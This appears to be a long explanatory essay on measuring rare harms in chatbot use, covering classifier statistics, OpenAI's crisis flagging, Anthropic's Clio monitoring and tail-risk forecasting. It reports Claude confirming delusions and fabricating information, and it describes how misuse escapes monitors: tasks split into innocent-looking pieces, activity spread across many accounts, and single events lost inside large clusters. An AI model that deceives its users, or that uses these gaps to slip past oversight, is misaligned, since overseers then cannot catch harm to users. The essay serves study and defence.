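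Because real cases are rare, OpenAI also tests its models on deliberately difficult conversations. In a set of more than 1,000 about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 model responded as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go badly, so the remaining 9% can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people ChatGPT fails each week.

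In a 2026 update, OpenAI reported that safe responses from a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, had improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. These figures again describe ChatGPT's answers and do not update the number of people in crisis. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, covering the second half of 2026, in early 2027.

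### Why false alarms outnumber rare cases

Suppose that 100 of a million messages come from people in a mental health emergency. A classifier, software that sorts messages into categories, checks them all. Its *sensitivity* is 90%, which means it flags 90% of those 100 messages. Its *specificity* is 99.9%, which means it leaves 99.9% of the other messages unflagged.

| | Real cases | Other messages | Total |
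|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 998,900 | 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, but there are 10,000 harmless messages for every real case. Only 8% of the flagged messages are therefore real cases, and a company that reported 1,090 emergencies would overstate their number elevenfold.

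The same classifier would do well if emergencies were common. If 100,000 of the million messages were real emergencies, it would flag 90,000 of them and 900 other messages, so the raw count would be only 9% too low.

If OpenAI's percentages are raw counts, its classifier must have a higher specificity than this one. If it flagged only 0.01% of messages for psychosis or mania, at most 0.01% of messages were false alarms, so its specificity is at least 99.99%. The share of flagged messages that were real cases could still be anywhere from almost none to nearly all.

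Counting users gives the classifier more chances to be wrong, because any of a user's messages could be falsely flagged. At a specificity of 99.99%, someone who sends 25 harmless messages in a week has a 0.25% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.9999^25). That is more than three times the 0.07% of users that OpenAI reports for psychosis or mania. The calculation treats mistakes as independent, but they probably cluster among certain users, such as a novelist writing about a breakdown. OpenAI may also require more than one flag before it counts someone.

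### Correcting the count

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test*, set out the standard correction. Let π be the true prevalence, q the share of messages flagged, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The flagged messages are the real cases that the classifier catches plus the false alarms:

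q = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for π gives

π = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, q is 0.00109, so the formula gives 0.00009 ÷ 0.899, or about 0.0001, which is the correct rate of 100 cases per million.

The correction fails if the company's estimate of the classifier's specificity is even slightly wrong. In the next table, the classifier flags the same 1,090 messages each time, and only that estimate changes.

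| Assumed specificity | Expected false alarms per million | Corrected number of real cases |
|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | 2,000 | −1,013 |
| 99.89% | 1,100 | −11 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 99.91% | 900 | 211 |
| 100% | 0 | 1,211 |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point moves the estimate by about 1,100 cases, when there are only 100 to count. The estimate is then either twelve times the true number or negative. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. If the company assumed a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90%, it would estimate 113 cases, and if it assumed 100%, it would estimate 90.

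Measuring specificity this precisely takes a lot of data. If the classifier raised no false alarms on 3,000 harmless messages, the rule of three would show only that its specificity was probably at least 99.9%, which allows anywhere from zero to 1,000 false alarms per million. Measuring a specificity of 99.9% to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 384,000 harmless messages, and even then the corrected estimate could be anywhere from −11 to 211 per million.

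Those messages also have to resemble the ones people send. A classifier tested mostly on recipes and computer code will seem more specific than it is, because these are easier to tell apart from a crisis than song lyrics, fiction or nursing coursework.

### Reading the flagged messages

A company can avoid most of this difficulty by having people read what the classifier flags. At a minute per message, reading 1,090 messages would take about 18 hours. If the readers made no mistakes, they would confirm the 90 real cases and discard the rest, and the company would no longer need to know the classifier's specificity. If there were more flags, the company could have people read a random sample and estimate the share that were real.

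The ten cases that the classifier missed are much harder to count. They are among 998,910 unflagged messages, so a random sample of a few thousand would probably contain none of them. The company could estimate sensitivity from known cases instead. But somebody had to recognize those cases first, so they may be easier to detect than the ones nobody has found.

Reading every flag would also take a lot of staff time at ChatGPT's scale. Spending one minute on each of the 1.2 million people with possible signs of suicidal planning would take 20,000 hours a week, the work of 500 full-time readers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to examine.

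### Readers who rarely find anything

People are more likely to miss something if they seldom see it. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one image in ten contained a tool and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, they also gave up sooner on images where they had found none.

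Haste may be part of the problem. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people change their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found the effect more persistent in a series of harder tasks, including searches of simulated baggage X-rays. They concluded that people could still tell targets from other objects but wanted stronger evidence before reporting a target. Short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped.

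The effect also appears in hospitals. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a clinic's normal work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, and they missed 12%. An earlier laboratory study of radiologists by Gur and colleagues (2003) found no significant effect, but it tested no prevalence below 2%, which is far higher than in real screening.

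These results apply only partly to reading text. A person searching an image can stop before looking at all of it, and a reader skimming a long conversation can do the same, but this is less likely with a two-sentence message. The tendency to demand stronger evidence for rare things could affect the reading of both long conversations and short messages. The experiment closest to reading messages is Sawyer and Hancock's *Hacking the Human* (2018), in which participants handled 300 emails, some of them cyberattacks. Attacks were more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails than when they made up 5% or 20%.

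Rarity can also lead people to count more borderline cases, rather than miss real ones. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), participants judged whether written research proposals were ethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants began to reject ambiguous ones that they would earlier have accepted. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that feedback helps explain which effect occurs. In their visual task, participants told after each answer whether they were right tended to miss rare targets, while those without feedback tended to broaden their idea of what counted as a target.

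People who read ChatGPT conversations seldom learn what happened to the user, so they might overcount emergencies instead of missing them. It is therefore unsafe to apply the 30% from the visual experiments to these readers. A company can test its own readers by mixing known cases into their queue and counting how many they recognize.

Reading only flagged messages should reduce any effect of rarity, because real cases make up 8% of the flags in the example, compared with 0.01% of all messages. If the readers missed 16%, as the volunteers did at a prevalence of 10%, they would confirm about 76 of the 90 real cases.

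### Raine v. OpenAI

A correct flag helps only if someone acts on it. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide that April at 16. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They also allege that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

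False alarms are unlikely to explain 377 flags from one person. A classifier with 99.9% specificity would produce that many false alarms only after about 377,000 harmless messages, unless something about the user's writing kept misleading it. The rising weekly count was also stronger evidence than any single message.

According to the complaint, nobody ended the conversations or told Adam's parents. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the Raines' law firm, Edelson, also describes repeated flags without meaningful intervention. OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer and said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

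Software can score messages without anyone reviewing the scores. A New York Times investigation, reprinted by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

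OpenAI later described a policy under which ChatGPT directs suicidal users to crisis lines, while human reviewers handle conversations in which someone plans to harm others. The company has since added alerts for parents who link their accounts to a teenager's. Chakarian (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that these alerts can also fail.

### Tumbler Ridge

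On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. The victims were her mother, her half-brother, five students and a teacher. OpenAI had found her ChatGPT conversations eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, described the company's decisions in a letter to a Canadian minister. In June 2025, an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". About a dozen employees had debated whether to contact the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026).

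The classifier had therefore worked, and the conversations had reached human reviewers. What happened next is disputed. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, describes 30 complaints filed that September by people present at the shooting, who allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the public relations team overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that public relations or politics had influenced the decision.

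After the ban, the attacker opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching repeat offenders missed. O'Leary wrote that the company discovered it only after her name became public. The Canadian Press reported in *No mention of concerns from OpenAI day after Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) that OpenAI did not mention its earlier concerns at a planned meeting with British Columbia officials the day after the shooting. OpenAI asked the province for the RCMP's contact information a day after the meeting.

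It is uncertain whether a referral would have stopped the attack. British Columbia has sued OpenAI, asserting that one telephone call could have prevented it (Owen, 2026, in *B.C. sues OpenAI*). But local police already knew of other worrying behavior by the attacker (Mother Jones, 2026). A report from OpenAI might have persuaded them to act, or it might have had no more effect than the other warnings.

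### How many users to report

O'Leary's letter says that OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria, because someone planning violence may not tell ChatGPT the target, means and timing. Under the new criteria, and with no improvement in detection, the company would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

In another case, a Florida man told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described where he would wait for her. OpenAI reviewed the conversations and did report him to the FBI, according to Park Ji-eun (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24. Local police arrested him, and he pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation, though nobody can know whether he would have carried out the plan. He had named a target and a time, so the decision to report him was much easier than it would have been with vaguer talk of violence.

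Reporting more people can cause harm, because most users who write about violence will never commit any. According to Edelson's account, OpenAI was concerned that an unannounced police visit could distress a young person. Mistaken reports would also quickly become unmanageable. If OpenAI wrongly reported just one in a million of its 800 million weekly users, police would receive 800 mistaken reports a week, or more than 10,000 a quarter.

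OpenAI made just over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 15 a week, or roughly one for every 50 million weekly users. Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI gave no figure for an earlier quarter and no breakdown by outcome. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, also notes the lack of a baseline. The total therefore does not show how many reports were justified or how many dangerous users OpenAI decided not to report.

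An outside expert could check those decisions by blindly rereading randomly chosen accounts, as in the Broiler Chicken protocol. This would show whether reviewers apply the criteria consistently, but it would probably miss a single disastrous mistake.

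## Anthropic's machine reading of Claude conversations

Software can read far more conversations than people can, which seems to make sampling unnecessary. If the hypothetical chat service has a billion conversations a day, ten of them catastrophic, people who read a random million have a 99% chance of missing all ten. A machine that reads the whole billion and recognizes 90% of catastrophic conversations would find nine of the ten on average.

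The cost is manageable for a large company. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Clio*, a paper on Anthropic's tool for analyzing Claude conversations, that processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, processing a billion conversations a day would cost about $490,000 daily. If the machine wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000, people would also have to read 100,000 false alarms a day. That would take about 210 full-time readers, compared with 2,100 for the random sample of a million.

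The 90% figure is the weak point because somebody has to measure it, and Anthropic's published work gives some idea of how hard that is. That work also describes harm that a machine can miss even when it correctly interprets every conversation it reads.

### How Clio works

OpenAI's classifiers look for kinds of conversation that somebody has defined in advance. Anthropic built Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", to find uses of Claude that nobody had thought to look for. It works in five steps:

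1. A small Claude model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, in at most two sentences. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. Another program converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means uses these to sort the conversations into groups, often thousands of them.
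3. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few user accounts.
4. A larger Claude model reads 50 random summaries from each remaining group and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and a short description. Another model checks the descriptions, and Clio removes any group whose description contains private information.
5. Claude arranges the groups under broader headings, which analysts can browse on a map.

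Clio can analyze a sample of conversations instead of all of them. The published analyses used random samples of 25,000 to 2.3 million conversations, so sampling error remained.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the stages by hand. Reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there.

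Anthropic's researchers also tested Clio on conversations that Claude had written about known topics. Clio matched 94% of 19,476 ordinary conversations to the correct topic out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. It matched 84% of 19,488 conversations on worrying subjects, such as making illegal drugs, to the correct topic out of 18. Claude's evasiveness about these subjects probably explains part of the drop, and may also have made the test conversations worse. Both tests averaged about 1,000 conversations per topic, so they are good evidence that Clio can measure common topics, but they could not show whether it would notice a topic that came up once.

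### The abuse that Clio found

Clio's best results came from patterns across many accounts. In one large group of conversations, users asked for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and banned them. Another group came from accounts that used the same elaborate prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. Investigators followed a third lead to accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

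Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for gaps in Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. A Claude model scored 500,000 random conversations from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely concerning), and the researchers compared the average score of each group of conversations with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of a group of unrestrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

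This comparison treats the Claude model's score as correct. Its scores agreed well with human scores on 200 conversations (a correlation of 0.84), but the comparison would not have revealed harmful conversations that both the model and the classifiers labeled harmless.

### Why one-off events disappear

Discarding small groups protects people whose conversations are unusual enough to identify them. It also removes any group that consists only of one person's conversations planning an attack. Anthropic does not publish its minimum size, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too small a group. If Clio read a random million of the hypothetical service's billion conversations, a pattern would have to appear in about 50,000 conversations a day to reach a minimum of 50 in the sample.

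Anthropic turns off the minimum group sizes when it uses Clio for safety investigations, but a single event can still go unnoticed. K-means puts every conversation in some group, however poor the fit. If one catastrophic conversation is in a group of 1,000, its summary has a 5% chance of being among the 50 that the naming model reads. Even if the model reads it, its instructions are to write a title that reflects most of the group, not one or two members.

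Averaging the scores has the same effect. In a group of 100 conversations, 99 harmless ones and one with the worst possible score give an average of 1.04. Tamkin and colleagues' chart comparing scores with flags left out every group below 1.75. They acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse". They also keep the number of groups secret, because knowing it could help abusers estimate how much coordinated activity would escape notice.

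These losses come from the grouping, since the model has already scored each conversation separately. Staff could read the highest-scoring conversations individually, but they would then have to sort out the false alarms themselves. They can also narrow the collection before grouping it. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about American politics and ran Clio only on those, which makes it easier for a small political pattern to form its own group.

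### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

In a later study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's machine readers to find conversations in which Claude might give people false beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over decisions that depend on their own values, and to measure how common these conversations were. They call this disempowerment "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do.

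The researchers randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. No person read the raw conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233 from "none" to "severe" on the three kinds of disempowerment and on four factors that might make it worse, such as the user's vulnerability.

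The table gives the main results. The last column applies each rate to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, as Sharma and colleagues do for the first two rows.

| Finding | Share of conversations | Approximate number in the sample | Implied number a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 | 76,000 |
| Severe user vulnerability | About 0.3% | 4,500 | 300,000 |
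| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 720 | 48,000 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 | 18,000 |

In the first row, a case is severe if Claude confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user, or supplies fabricated information. Sharma and colleagues stress that even low rates affect many people at this scale. However, they expect the rates to differ between chatbots, so the daily totals are only illustrations.

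With 1,140 severe cases, the relative margin of error from sampling is only about 6%, but the models' mistakes could affect the result far more.

As a check, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating in 74% of the 350 comparisons and was within one level in 96%. The 96% figure is generous because it counts a moderate case rated as severe as a success. The sample also deliberately included many conversations that looked severe, which is useful for testing whether the model recognizes severe cases but makes the sample poorly suited to measuring how often it wrongly rates a conversation as severe. The model rated only about 1% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe for distorted beliefs. As with OpenAI's counts of emergencies, a false alarm rate of 1% could account for all of them. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their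 rates as precise.

### What the screener threw away

Sharma and colleagues used another sample to estimate how often the small screening model missed cases. They ran both models on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The screener threw out 12% of the conversations in which the larger model found something moderate or severe. This resembles an elusion test, with the larger model in place of the expert reviewer. If the screener also missed 12% of severe cases in the main study, the estimate of 76,000 a day would rise to about 86,000.

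That correction may not carry over, because the two collections are very different. The screener kept 22% of the rated conversations but only 7% of the ordinary ones. Testing the ordinary discards directly would be harder, because a 12% miss rate would leave only about 155 severe cases among 1.39 million discarded conversations. A random sample of 5,000 discards would have about a 43% chance of including at least one. Neither test would reveal cases that both models fail to recognize.

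A count of zero is even harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in which a user had clearly adopted a moral judgment at odds with their own values. By the rule of three, that puts the rate at no more than two per million. But the researchers had no known example to test the classifier on, so it might miss such a conversation.

The hypothetical service would have to test its machine with planted cases too. If the machine caught all 300 planted cases, its miss rate for similar conversations would probably be at most 1%. That limit would not cover other kinds of conversation, and the most dangerous user may do something the test writers did not imagine.

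### The espionage campaign of 2025

Some harm is visible only across several exchanges. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic considers Chinese state-sponsored used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. The attackers said they worked for security firms that were testing defenses. Their software divided the attacks into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking a password, that each looked legitimate on its own. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

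Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. It attributes the detection to the "sustained nature of the attack", but does not say which system detected it or how long the attackers had been active. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second. Over the next ten days, investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they identified them, and notified victims and the authorities. They used Claude to analyze the large amount of data involved.

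The pattern of activity therefore mattered more than any one conversation. A pattern across accounts may have revealed the campaign, but heavy use of a single account could have done so too. Connections between accounts probably mattered more once the investigators were tracing the rest of the operation.

A pattern of requests can be strong evidence even when each request is weak evidence. Suppose a certain kind of request is 1.5 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest security tester. One such request is very weak evidence, but forty independent ones multiply the odds of an attacker by 1.5^40, or about 11 million. Real requests are not independent, so the true figure would be much lower, but the evidence still accumulates. The evidence does not accumulate if the attacker spreads the 40 requests over 40 accounts that nobody can connect.

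Anthropic could see only the attackers' use of Claude, so it could not observe much of the campaign. It found evidence that the attackers had passed their access to other teams, but it could follow those teams' work only if they also used Claude.

### How Anthropic detected misuse in 2026

Anthropic combines machine reading with other ways of finding misuse. Its *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, the staff who enforce its rules, intelligence partners and public information as sources of leads. Anthropic used both automated safeguards and human investigations to identify 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That number covers only the misuse it found and does not measure how much it missed.

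Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a classifier correctly blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application also mentioned a military research institute, which led Anthropic to investigate further. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. A random sample the same size as the flagged set would have been very unlikely to reveal this platform.

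In other cases, a classifier had little to flag. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and Anthropic said the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". Two researchers working on venoms and toxins also met little resistance, because the biology classifier targets known weapons and their work could equally have led to medicines.

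Spreading activity over many accounts can make each one look ordinary. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and saved at least some of the answers to train its own models. It used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, which each averaged fewer than six requests a day. Alibaba's similar campaign reached nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 each, which is much easier to notice.

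Targeted searches also help here. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had military uses. Investigators had to know which institutions to look for, so the search would have missed any scientist who concealed an affiliation.

### Privacy and missing data

Reading every conversation requires access to those that people consider private. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that about 10% of raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group. About 1.5% of Clio's first summaries contained such information, and in a test on 5,000 conversations, none of the final group descriptions did. An automated checker made these judgments, and it had been right 98% of the time on a separate set of examples.

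Anthropic weakens those protections for safety investigations, because with them fully in place Clio could show that a dangerous pattern existed but not who was behind it. In these investigations, Anthropic drops the final privacy check and the minimum group sizes, and it can trace results back to individual accounts. It limits access to a small number of authorized staff and does not ban anyone automatically on the basis of Clio's groups.

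Some conversations are outside the sampling frame. Anthropic's published Clio results exclude business customers, and its safety runs exclude certain organizations whose data it has agreed not to retain. Such agreements protect trade secrets and patient records, but they can also hide abuse. The platform in the chikungunya case used a service with zero data retention to hide the content of its requests. Its developers used Claude for their own work outside that service, through gray-market resellers and fake accounts. After Anthropic banned all the accounts linked to the platform, the operator was back within days, and its customers kept reaching Claude through partners that did not retain data.

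Deletion also limits research. Sharma and colleagues wanted to know whether disempowerment had become more common over the previous year. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so they used more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, which the company keeps longer. Moderate and severe cases increased, particularly from about June 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, users had become more open, or different people had started leaving ratings. They also examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow someone whose beliefs shifted a little in each of 50 conversations.

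In its September report, Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biology will require some data retention, along with checks on who users are and where they work. Longer retention would make it easier to connect exchanges that look innocent separately. It would also leave more private conversations for hackers to steal or for courts to demand, as courts demanded millions of them in the lyrics and news cases.

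## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in testing

Before a company releases a model, it has test results but no user conversations to read. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million queries would almost certainly not appear in the test, but it would happen about 100 times a day in a model that processes a billion queries daily.

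Some researchers try to estimate the chance of failures too rare to appear in testing. They measure something other than the number of failures, such as how close the model came to failing, and assume that a pattern in those measurements continues beyond the test.

### How likely one query is to get a harmful answer

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply the next time. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a particular query produces a particular behavior the query's *elicitation probability*. Testing each query once would rarely distinguish an elicitation probability of one in a thousand from one in a billion, because the model would almost certainly refuse both queries.

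If users send n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The few highest probabilities often account for much of this risk. They also tend to rise with the number of queries, just as the tallest person in a crowd of a million is probably taller than the tallest in a crowd of a hundred. The developer therefore has to forecast the highest probability among many more queries than it has tested.

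### Extending a straight line

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum follows one of three families of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel family, describes a transformed version of the elicitation probability p:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. If the assumption holds, the highest scores follow a straight line:

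ln(share of queries with a higher score) = a × score + b

The slope a is negative, since fewer queries have higher scores. The forecast takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of every test query.
2. Convert the probabilities to scores and keep the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line to those ten points.
4. To forecast the highest probability among n queries, set the share to 1/n, read the score off the line and convert it back.

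Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The highest elicitation probability is one in 1,000 (10⁻³), and the tenth highest is one in a million (10⁻⁶). The tenth highest marks the top 1% of queries and the highest marks the top 0.1%, so the exponent halves when the share becomes ten times smaller. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent halves again each time the share shrinks by another factor of ten.

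| Queries | Highest elicitation probability expected | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | One in a million | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 (the test) | One in 1,000 | 10⁻³ |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.2% | 10⁻¹·⁵ |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 18% | 10⁻⁰·⁷⁵ |

If the other scores also lie on this line, asking every test query once would have had about a 0.13% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. With 100,000 similar queries from users, the chance would be about 77%.

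The forecast is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test. If the highest probability had been one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, a line through the same two ranks would predict 1.7% for 100,000 queries instead of 18%. Using ten points reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are still highly sensitive.

The choice of family also partly determines the forecast, because on any such line the highest elicitation probability approaches 100% as the number of queries grows. The method can therefore forecast that high probabilities will appear only after a very large number of queries, but it can't forecast that a model's worst query will never exceed, say, one in a million. Jones and colleagues support the choice mainly by analogy with how language models improve with more training, and by the fact that the line often fits.

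### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In most experiments, the researchers measured the probability that the model being tested would write one particular harmful sentence, or a key word in it. They could compute this probability directly, without generating thousands of answers, but it excludes answers that give the same information in other words.

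The researchers made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for larger sets, which stood in for deployment. Their method fitted a line to the ten highest scores, while the baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The table shows the average forecast errors as multiples, so tenfold means ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Larger set | Average error, straight line | Average error, bell curve |
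|---|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 10,000 to 90,000 queries | About 50-fold | About 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 100,000 queries | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 10,000 to 500,000 queries | About 20-fold | About 300-fold |

The straight line clearly did better, though its average error of 50-fold is large. Forecasts of the highest probability were within tenfold of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% and the 50-fold average describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of these errors involve tiny probabilities, because a model rarely writes one exact sentence. The straight line's forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell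 curve. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

A smaller experiment came closer to real use. The researchers sampled 100 or 500 complete answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for keywords. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were typically within a factor of about 1.5. Sometimes no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but one in the larger set did. A developer would most want to know about these cases, and the method predicted 75% of them.

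Jones and colleagues also wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for Claude, such as to act as a medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The straight line's forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. But when they averaged over random groups of ten questions, the straight line had no clear advantage. Claude's choices on such questions may also differ from what it would do in a real task.

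The largest sets were at most about a thousand times the size of the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked a forecast across the millionfold increase from 1,000 queries to a billion. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, so the experiments don't cover changes in the kind of query.

### Sampling where failures are likely

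The forecast needs an elicitation probability for each test query. Measuring a low probability by repeating the query takes many answers. For example, seeing a one-in-10,000 event about ten times takes 100,000 answers. *Importance sampling* reduces this number by sampling more often where failures are likely and then correcting for the oversampling.

Suppose a million conversations include 10,000 about a dangerous subject, and all 100 failures are among those 10,000. A random sample of 2,000 conversations has about an 18% chance of including a failure. If reviewers instead randomly draw 1,000 conversations about the dangerous subject and 1,000 from the rest, they should find about ten failures.

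Ten failures in 2,000 is 0.5%, which is 50 times the true rate of 0.01%. Conversations on the dangerous subject make up 1% of the collection but half of the sample, so each failure among them should count as 1% ÷ 50%, or 0.02 of a failure. The ten failures then count as 0.2, and 0.2 ÷ 2,000 gives the correct 0.01%. In general,

estimated rate = sum of the weights of the failures found ÷ number of draws

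where a record's weight is its ordinary chance of being drawn divided by its chance under the new scheme.

The estimate is correct on average wherever the failures are, but it can be unreliable if the reviewers have misjudged where to look. If another 100 failures were scattered among the 990,000 ordinary conversations, the 1,000 draws from that group would have about a 10% chance of including one. The reviewers would usually conclude that there were about 100 failures instead of 200. If they did draw one, its weight of 1.98 would add 990 failures to the estimate.

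### Using an unsafe copy of the model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply this idea to a model's answers. They alter the model's internal activity while it runs to weaken its tendency to refuse. The altered copy gives harmful answers much more often, so they sample from the copy and weight each harmful answer by

probability that the original writes this answer ÷ probability that the copy writes it

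If the copy produces a certain answer once in 100 times and the original produces it once in a million, the answer gets a weight of 1/10,000. The copy must not be too different from the original, because answers that the original would almost never produce are of little use. Angell and colleagues therefore tune the strength of the alteration and can switch back to the original model partway through an answer.

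They first showed that asking a model once can miss requests it would sometimes answer harmfully. They put 313 harmful requests to five small, openly available models. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The figures for Olmo 3 7B were 0.3% and 18%.

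Importance sampling used 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to reach matching estimates, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. It was also at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at estimating how often two models flattered users or invented facts in response to leading questions.

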